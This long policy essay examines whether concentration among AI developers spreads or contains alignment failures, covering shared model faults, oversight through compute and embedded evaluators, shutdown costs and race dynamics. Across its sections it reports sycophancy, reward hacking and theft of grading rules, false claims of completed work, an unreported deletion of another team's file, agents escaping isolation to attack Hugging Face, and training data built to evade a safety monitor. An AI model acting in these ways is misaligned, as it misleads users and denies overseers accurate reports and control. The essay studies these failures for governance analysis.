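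The insurer could collect 1,000 old claims whose correct outcome it knows and run them through all four models. If two models each got 50 wrong, they would share two or three errors by chance and about 21 if r were 0.4. Suppose r was 0.8 for Providers A and B and 0.4 for every other pair. The four providers would then be equivalent to 1.48 unrelated ones. If the insurer swapped B's 30% of the work with C's 20%, its HHI would stay at 0.30, but the equivalent number would rise to 1.55. The gain is small, but it requires no new supplier if C can do B's tasks as well.

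Tieman and Markou estimate disparity without a set of tasks with known answers, which many users don't have. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor, a program that shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models build text in similar ways. The researchers also shuffled the characters in each answer and repeated the calculation to remove the effects of length and the mix of characters.

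Pairs of models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou then scored every possible group of five models by its effective number of distinct members, known as the Vendi score. Under majority vote, the 200 most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6.

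The improvement is small partly because the 38 models had little diversity, even though they came from 20 providers. Tieman and Markou suspect that developers use similar data and methods, and that some models may have learned from the outputs of others. They tested only questions with fixed answers, so their measure may not predict shared faults in AI agents that carry out long tasks.

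## Could one alignment failure reach many users at once?

Tests with fixed answers show how often models share mistakes, but less about lasting habits, such as flattering users or cheating on tasks, which can affect thousands of conversations before anyone notices. The same bad habit can reach many users because they use copies of one model, the developer updates all the copies together, their models descend from the same base model, or several developers use similar training data and methods.

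### Copies of one model

All customers of a closed model send their requests to copies with identical weights, so every copy has the same tendencies. The copies won't necessarily misbehave at the same time, because a model's output is usually partly random. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks and its customers give it a million tasks a day. It will cheat about 10,000 times a day, but a customer with 50 daily tasks will see no cheating on about 60% of days. Each customer may see too few cases to notice the pattern.

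A strong tendency is easier to find than a weak one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the model tried various elaborate methods to steal the grading rules.

Copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently, because each customer can add its own opening instructions, known as a system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in a way that gave it a preference for wolves. The model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when given the system prompt used in training, but in 0.9% when given a different one. A fault could therefore be obvious at one hospital and invisible at another that uses the same model.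 But if a common phrase or a date triggered the fault, many copies could misbehave at once.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so this was misalignment as well as an irritation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

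| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only a tenth of them used the sycophantic GPT‑4o update while it was live, it reached 50 million people. Other developers' customers did not receive the update, so using a different company protected them from this fault.

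OpenAI traced the problem to the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment, so the causes are less certain than the timeline.

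The checks before release also failed to catch the sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A small trial limits how many people a fault can reach, but it cannot detect flattery if it measures success by what users like. The preference for agreeable answers that distorted the training probably distorted the trial too.

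### Models descended from the same base

Companies often adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of data, so the new model keeps any of the original's behaviors that the extra training does not remove. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. This can also pass on the teacher's behaviors, even when the outputs seem unrelated to them.

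Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student began to name cats as its favourite animal. The student inherits the trait if it shares a base model with the teacher, according to the summary of their findings in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

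A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the student starts with the base model's weights, and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount d. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd. Training reduces that gap by changing the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this change by d shows whether it points towards the teacher:

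dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so a small training step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves the distance in that direction unchanged, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards liking cats, although the calculation does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the argument no longer holds.

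Later tests gave conflicting results on how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the Qwen and OLMo model families. For example, an OLMo student of a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named cats in 1.7% of its answers, compared with 1.5% before training.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits passed weakly between model families. It reports training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites research by Draganov and colleagues in which traits crossed between families when the teacher wrote ordinary text instead of numbers.

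*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) poses the strongest challenge to the condition. It varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and design, and found that transfer did not require the teacher and student to share any of these. The experiments used models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so the result may not apply to commercial products. Together, the tests suggest that a shared base makes transfer much stronger but is not always necessary.

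Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably spreads habits. In their tests, it occurred only with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. But many companies use LoRA because it is cheap. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not publish the details of that service, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA also explains that result.

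These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences and do not show how often commercial models inherit dangerous behavior. Still, they are a reason to record which base model each product comes from, as well as which company sells it.

### Shared training data and methods

A narrow flaw in training data can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The resulting model also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, all on subjects unrelated to programming. If several developers bought the same flawed data, their models could acquire similar faults without sharing any weights.

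Developers screen training data to prevent this, but harmful data can pass the screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned without triggering a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

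The researchers deliberately made the game one-sided, and the monitor was only one of several defences. So their result shows that such data can exist, but it doesn't show that developers have trained commercial models on it. It also shows why several developers with similar screens could miss the same flaw.

Similar faults already appear in models from different developers. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

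NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked 12 frontier agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four-fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Just over half of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report. These runs missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. A customer who used a second company's agent to check the first could easily get two misleading reports.

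Training methods are a plausible shared cause. If developers reward models for passing automatic checks, a model can pass them without doing the work. But these tests show only that the models have the same kind of fault. To identify the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different methods.

### Agents that copy one another

Cheating can also spread after training, when agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the researcher told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing any colleague's work. Among agents that saw a colleague's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

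Agents cheated less when an AI reviewer had rejected another agent's cheat, but 34% still cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to new tasks. On a fresh problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

If an organisation lets many agents read the same project history, a fault could spread among them without any change to the models' weights. If one agent cheats, others could copy its example from the history even after that agent is replaced.

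### More developers or fewer?

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of releasing a seriously misaligned model. With four developers whose faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, compared with 5% if there is only one developer. But if the four have equal shares of users, a fault at one of them would reach a quarter of users instead of all of them. On average, 5% of users are affected in both cases.

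Which arrangement is safer depends on how harm grows with the share of users affected. The illustrative table below gives average harm as a percentage of the harm from a fault that reaches everyone. In the disaster rows, that percentage is the chance of the disaster. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5, modeled as a 50% chance that all four developers have the same outcome and a 50% chance that their outcomes are unrelated.

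| How harm depends on the share affected | One developer | Four, unrelated faults | Four, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is proportional to the share | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harm is proportional to the square of the share | 5% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Disaster only if more than half of users are affected | 5% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Disaster if any model is misaligned | 5% | 18.5% | 11.8% |

Sycophancy probably comes closest to the first row, since flattering twice as many people does roughly twice the damage. If users need to switch to an unaffected provider, harm grows faster than the affected provider's share, because rivals are less likely to have room for a large provider's customers than for a small one's. In that case, having several developers is better, provided their faults are not strongly correlated.

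The last row applies if one misaligned system could cause a disaster alone, for example through a cyberattack. A company with 1% of users would then add about as much risk as the market leader. Having fewer developers would therefore be safer, unless the remaining ones became less careful.

The 5% chance of a fault could depend on the number of developers. New companies might have less money for safety work, or competition might lead all developers to rush their releases. If harm grows with the square of the share of users affected, four developers with unrelated faults are safer than one with a 5% chance of a fault, as long as each of the four has less than about a 14% chance. If any misaligned model is enough to cause a disaster, each of the four would need a chance below 1.3%.

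Spreading users more evenly can reduce one of these dangers without increasing the other. If four developers already exist and one has almost all the customers, moving some customers to the other three reduces how many users a single fault can reach, without adding another developer that might build a misaligned model. The conflict arises when diversification requires new companies that can build equally dangerous systems.

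For the faults users have met so far, such as flattery and false reports, the share of users affected is a better guide to harm than the number of developers. The number of developers matters more as individual systems become able to do more damage.

### How much do current models differ?

The calculation above gives every developer the same chance of a fault, but current models differ widely. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

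| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

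Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are almost 55 percentage points apart, while the best models from Google and OpenAI are only about 7 points apart. An analyst who treats Google as a single source of risk would have to give both Gemini models the same score. For this kind of fault, it is much better to measure dependence by model version than by developer. A company's records should therefore show which version does each task and when the version changes.

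Knowing which company developed a model still helps somewhat in predicting its behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, which suggests that their training methods or priorities reduce cheating. A developer also decides when to update its models, and one decision can affect several of them. Analysts therefore need to examine both the developer and the model version.

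These differences can matter more than diversification. If a firm with tasks like Gray Swan's moved half its work from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash, its HHI would improve from 1 to 0.5, but the expected rate of cheating on its tasks would rise from 0.8% to 31.8%.

But such a firm should not rely on the exact percentages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval (the range of rates consistent with the test) runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Results also vary between tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant when agents faced malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. A buyer worried about such attacks might choose differently from one worried about cheating.

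Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its averages do not show whether two models cheat in the same scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash might cheat in every scenario where Gemini 4 Neon does, and in many others. If so, replacing Flash with Neon would make cheating much rarer but would not remove the cases where both models cheat.

### Repairing a shared model once

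Supporters of a shared model can reply that experts need to inspect and repair it only once for everyone to benefit. The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument. OpenAI reduced the harm with one change to the system prompt and then restored the old version for all users in about a day. If thousands of organisations had run their own modified copies, many might have taken months to make the same repair.

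Repairs may also become easier. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI agents to find training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. In an early test, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, a hundredth to a thousandth of the data used in published training procedures for open-weight models. The trained model's scores on the ten failures approached those of the released version. But the study measured only these failures, so it does not show that the agent aligned the model as a whole.

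Concentration could reduce risk if it made inspections much better. Suppose a thorough inspection at a single developer catches 80% of serious faults, while smaller teams at four separate developers each catch 50%. If each developer starts with a 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance that one remains after inspection is 1% at the single developer and 2.5% at each of the four. On average, a smaller share of users is affected with one developer. If harm grows with the square of that share, however, four developers are still slightly safer, with an average harm of 0.7% compared with 1%.

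Relying on a single inspection also means that any fault it misses reaches every copy of the model. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed a fault that users noticed within days. Comparing copies would not have revealed the fault, because they all had it. Subtler faults might last much longer, because inspectors could miss them too. In the wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues, for example, a test with the wrong system prompt would have found almost no sign of the preference.

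Repairing the original model does not repair every model derived from it. A developer can replace a closed model on its own servers, but it cannot change copies of open weights that users have already downloaded. Student models trained from a faulty teacher model also have their own weights, so repairing the teacher does not change them. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which then reaches everyone who uses the updated model. For example, OpenAI intended the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to be an improvement.

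### Shared faults and coordinated systems

A fault can reach millions of users without any cooperation between AI systems. Copies of GPT-4o all flattered people because they had the same weights, without needing information about each other. Coordination would require systems to pursue a common goal and adjust their actions to one another, which they could do by communicating or by responding to a signal that each recognised.

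Agents from a single developer have already coordinated on a large scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were mainly trying to learn how its automatic scorer worked. The attack did not depend on OpenAI's market share, because the agents were running in the company's own tests.

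There appears to be no published case of misaligned models at different customers, or from different developers, carrying out a common plan. Such coordination remains a hypothesis, whereas sycophancy, cheating and misleading reports have been observed. Vaid's experiments show something closer to imitation, since an agent can copy another agent's cheating without sharing any wider goal.

If copies of one model could cooperate but models from different developers could not, harm might grow faster than the share of users affected. That would strengthen the case for limiting the share of users that any one model has. If models from different developers could cooperate just as easily, dividing users among them would give much less protection. The Hugging Face attack involved only one developer's agents, so it cannot show which case is more likely.

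## Does concentration give safety oversight more leverage?

The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests rather than with a customer. Inspectors who want to catch such faults early have only a few developers to check. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the dangers of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the notes a model writes while working on a task).

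METR's assessment of these four developers covered one month. If an inspection takes a team of six, inspecting five developers would take 30 people, while inspecting 5,000 would take 30,000, probably more than the number of people with the skills. But METR's assessment did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, and no law required the four companies to take part.

When there are few suppliers, a government also has to deal with only a few companies to restrict a model. In June 2026, one company withdrew two models worldwide within hours of a government order. If thousands of organisations had each run their own copies, officials would first have had to find every copy.

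### Computing power as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments could control AI more easily through its hardware than through its data, algorithms or researchers. This is because computing power is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and very few companies produce the chips. Evidence from 2026 supports all four points, but with important limits.

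Large AI data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts, not counting its network, and needs a large building with heavy cooling. Officials can find most such buildings in satellite images, although an owner could put one underground or inside a factory. But officials cannot tell from the images which models are running there. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by agents in a test environment that OpenAI itself believed was isolated. Satellite images would not have revealed that attack.

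A chip's owner can also cut off a user, but nobody can recall an algorithm or a model's weights once they are published. Cutting off only some users is harder, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

Hardware also limits who can run some open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes only half a byte, the weights need 1.4 terabytes of memory. The hospital server in Sapporo has about 1.1 terabytes, so it could not hold them. Many users would therefore have to rent machines from a cloud company, which could refuse them, whereas they could run smaller open-weight models on their own machines.

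Officials can count chips and measure their speed much more easily than they can measure researchers' talent. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues warn that such thresholds measure ability only roughly and need updating as methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, then in three years developers will be able to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with an eighth as many, and a 10²⁶ threshold would not require them to report it.

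Thresholds may now go out of date faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic in October 2026 judged that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The last property, a concentrated supply chain, is the clearest in the data, especially for advanced packaging and lithography. But the leverage belongs to the governments of the countries where these suppliers are based, which may not use it for safety. Akimitsu argues that competition authorities cannot reach most of these suppliers, so governments use export controls instead. Akimitsu also draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who say a government that controls the centre of a network has two distinct powers, to deny others access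 and to watch what passes through. The second may be more useful to a safety regulator, which could, for example, require cloud companies to report very large training runs.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Critics warned that this would push China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually end American leverage. Despite the restrictions, the Chinese company Moonshot AI has produced a powerful model, Kimi K3. British and American government testers had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The controls may have kept Chinese developers behind, but the test cannot show how good Kimi K3 would have been without the controls.

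Chip controls also work slowly, because existing data centres keep running without new deliveries. They can limit who will be able to train large models a few years from now, but in an emergency a government needs the cooperation of the developer or its cloud company.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, considers this too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Before release, a model can do damage inside the company developing it, and safety also depends on how that company monitors its models. Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

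With so few leading AI developers, one company's promise can quickly put pressure on the others. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that matters for safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can instead read the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto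 their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much such removals can matter. In this case Anthropic had a broader right, to remove any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers could not check most of its reasoning.

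The access still produced information that the public would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

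OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The terms of these agreements are narrower than Anthropic's. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements, using details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

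| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, and selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

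All three evaluators may explain how the limits affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can read about unreleased models, the ones Apollo Research considers most important to inspect early.

Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. She says employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied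 that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's September promise. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

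Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR criticized Anthropic's August report, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but they could still influence which questions it asks.

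METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so inspection is concentrated too. If its methods miss a certain kind of deception, they will probably miss it at both companies. Using several evaluators reduces this risk if their methods differ. So far, evaluators at both companies can see and report problems but have no power to stop a training run or a release.

### The cost of switching off a model

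If an inspector finds a dangerous fault, somebody still has to act on it, and that becomes harder as more people depend on the model. Suppose officials suspect a fault that would do 10 units of harm per user if it is real. A user who loses the service loses 1 unit, and one who switches to a rival loses 0.1. The officials should switch the model off if:

chance that the fault is real × harm per user > cost of the shutdown per user

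Suppose the rivals can handle 20% more work than usual. If the suspect model has 10% of the market, they can take all its users. The shutdown costs 0.1 per user, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 1%. If the model has 40% of the market, its rivals can take only 30% of its users. The average cost rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, so the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault is above 7.3%.

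Harm per user may also be greater when more people use the model. If it were four times as high for the larger model, that model's threshold would be 1.8%, still above the smaller model's. These numbers are invented, and they leave out pressure from users who would notice a shutdown immediately but might never notice the fault.

A shutdown is much less disruptive soon after a model's release, when most customers can easily return to an older model, as they could with Claude Fable 5. Customers have no safe fallback if the older model shares the fault or if they no longer have staff who can do the work.

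*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related distinction between delegating work and losing control. Delegation does not remove human control if people can still make the important decisions, replace the system and change the arrangement. Dependency first weakens their ability to replace the system. An authority may keep the legal right to order a shutdown long after a shutdown has become too expensive to carry out.

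### Influence, and the effect of a mistaken order

Large suppliers may also influence the officials who oversee them. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a company the means and the motive to gain political power, which it can then use to protect its market power. Customers can add to this influence, as when executives at other companies protested the June 2026 order.

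The US government's orders against Anthropic in February and June 2026 are evidence that large AI companies are not yet too powerful to regulate. But officials issued the orders while other suppliers and older models were available, so neither case shows what a government would do if it had no alternative.

The June order supports both sides of the argument about leverage. It was quick and simple to enforce, but it also affected many people outside the government's jurisdiction. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no contractual remedy. They also report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Other governments therefore depend on the same providers but have little leverage over them.

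The evidence behind the order was also in dispute. If Anthropic was right that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, the government took a useful tool from defenders around the world and did little to hinder attackers. A mistaken order against a company with 1% of users would do far less damage. Concentration increases the effect of both good and bad orders, so the quality of the evidence matters more. Much of that evidence currently comes from the companies.

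### How much use would supervision cover?

Supervising a few large companies works only if users stay with them. "Effective coverage" here means the share of AI use that would remain under supervision after some users had left to avoid it:

effective coverage = c × (1 − m)

Effective coverage is c × (1 − m), where c is the share of use that goes through supervised companies and m is the share of that use that would move to unsupervised providers. If supervised companies have 80% of use and 30% of it would move, effective coverage is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. No published index appears to measure oversight this way.

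Open-weight models can lower coverage through both terms. People who run their own copies are outside the supervised companies from the start, which reduces c. A good free model also gives everyone else an alternative to those companies, which increases m. The following table uses invented values.

| Situation | c | m | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Open-weight models take a quarter of the supervised companies' use | 60% | 30% | 42% |
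| They also become good enough for half of the remaining use to move | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Current data allow only a rough estimate of c. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 92% of sales in the revenue estimate that assigns Google $5 billion a quarter. If officials supervised these three companies and 30% of their use moved elsewhere, coverage would be 64%. On OpenRouter, American models handled only about 33% of activity in July 2026, so with the same 30% moving, coverage there would be at most 23% even if officials supervised every American developer. The true figure for all AI use could be between these two, but nobody has measured m.

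The share that would switch depends heavily on the task. British and American testers found that Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 tests of software vulnerabilities, while the best closed models did so in about 20. An attacker who needs that ability would lose a lot by switching to Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, but the testers had disabled their safeguards, so ordinary customers could not get the same result as easily.

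Average coverage can also obscure the loss of the users who matter most. If 1% of the supervised companies' users are attackers, and only they leave, coverage falls from 80% to about 79%, but the rule no longer reaches the people it was meant to stop. For dangers such as cyberattacks, it would be better to calculate coverage for dangerous uses alone, although officials would struggle to count them.

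Officials could partly restore coverage by supervising other layers. They could inspect an open-weight model before its release, which would benefit everyone who runs an unmodified copy but would miss modified ones. They could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough machines to run a model as large as Kimi K3. This would use the concentration of computing power to make up for the wide distribution of weights, but it would not reach smaller models or clouds in countries that refuse to cooperate.

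### Do fewer competitors race less?

Supporters of concentration also argue that with fewer developers, each would be under less pressure to release models before they are safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives the best-known version of this argument. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI turns out well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

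A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will therefore overtake if:

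s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e

If the leader's lead, Δ, is greater than e, it can keep its safety at 1. Otherwise, it has to reduce its safety to Δ/e to stay ahead. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the second team is then more likely to be close behind. The table gives the average chance of disaster if teams' abilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

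| Number of teams | Hostility e = 1 | Hostility e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

The model's comparisons are more useful than its percentages, which are not forecasts because the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. Reducing ten hostile teams to five lowers the danger only from 91% to 83%, while going from two teams to one eliminates it. In this version, the model therefore supports a monopoly much more strongly than a modest increase in concentration. Halving hostility among five teams helps about as much as reducing their number to two.

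Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can make a race more dangerous, because teams that know their rivals are close take greater risks. This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to remove material from the METR assessment. An evaluator who reads the secrets of several companies but publishes only conclusions can inform the public without telling each company exactly how far ahead the others are. The removals also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more.

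Later researchers have questioned several of the model's assumptions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that customers, liability law and regulation can reward safe products, so precautions do not always put a company behind. *To Regulate or Not* (Han and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect of safety rules depends on how risky the technology is and how soon someone could win. In some slow races in its model, society would do better if developers took more risks. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talking about AI as a race could increase hostility.

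The model also assumes that a monopolist takes every precaution because it has nothing to gain from speed. A real monopolist would still have investors who want revenue, and it could overlook a danger that a competitor would have found. A monopoly in the United States would not end the race with Chinese developers either. Gray Swan's tests give another reason for doubt, because one of Google's models cheated far more often than OpenAI's best model. Both companies compete in the same market, so competitive pressure alone cannot explain so large a difference.

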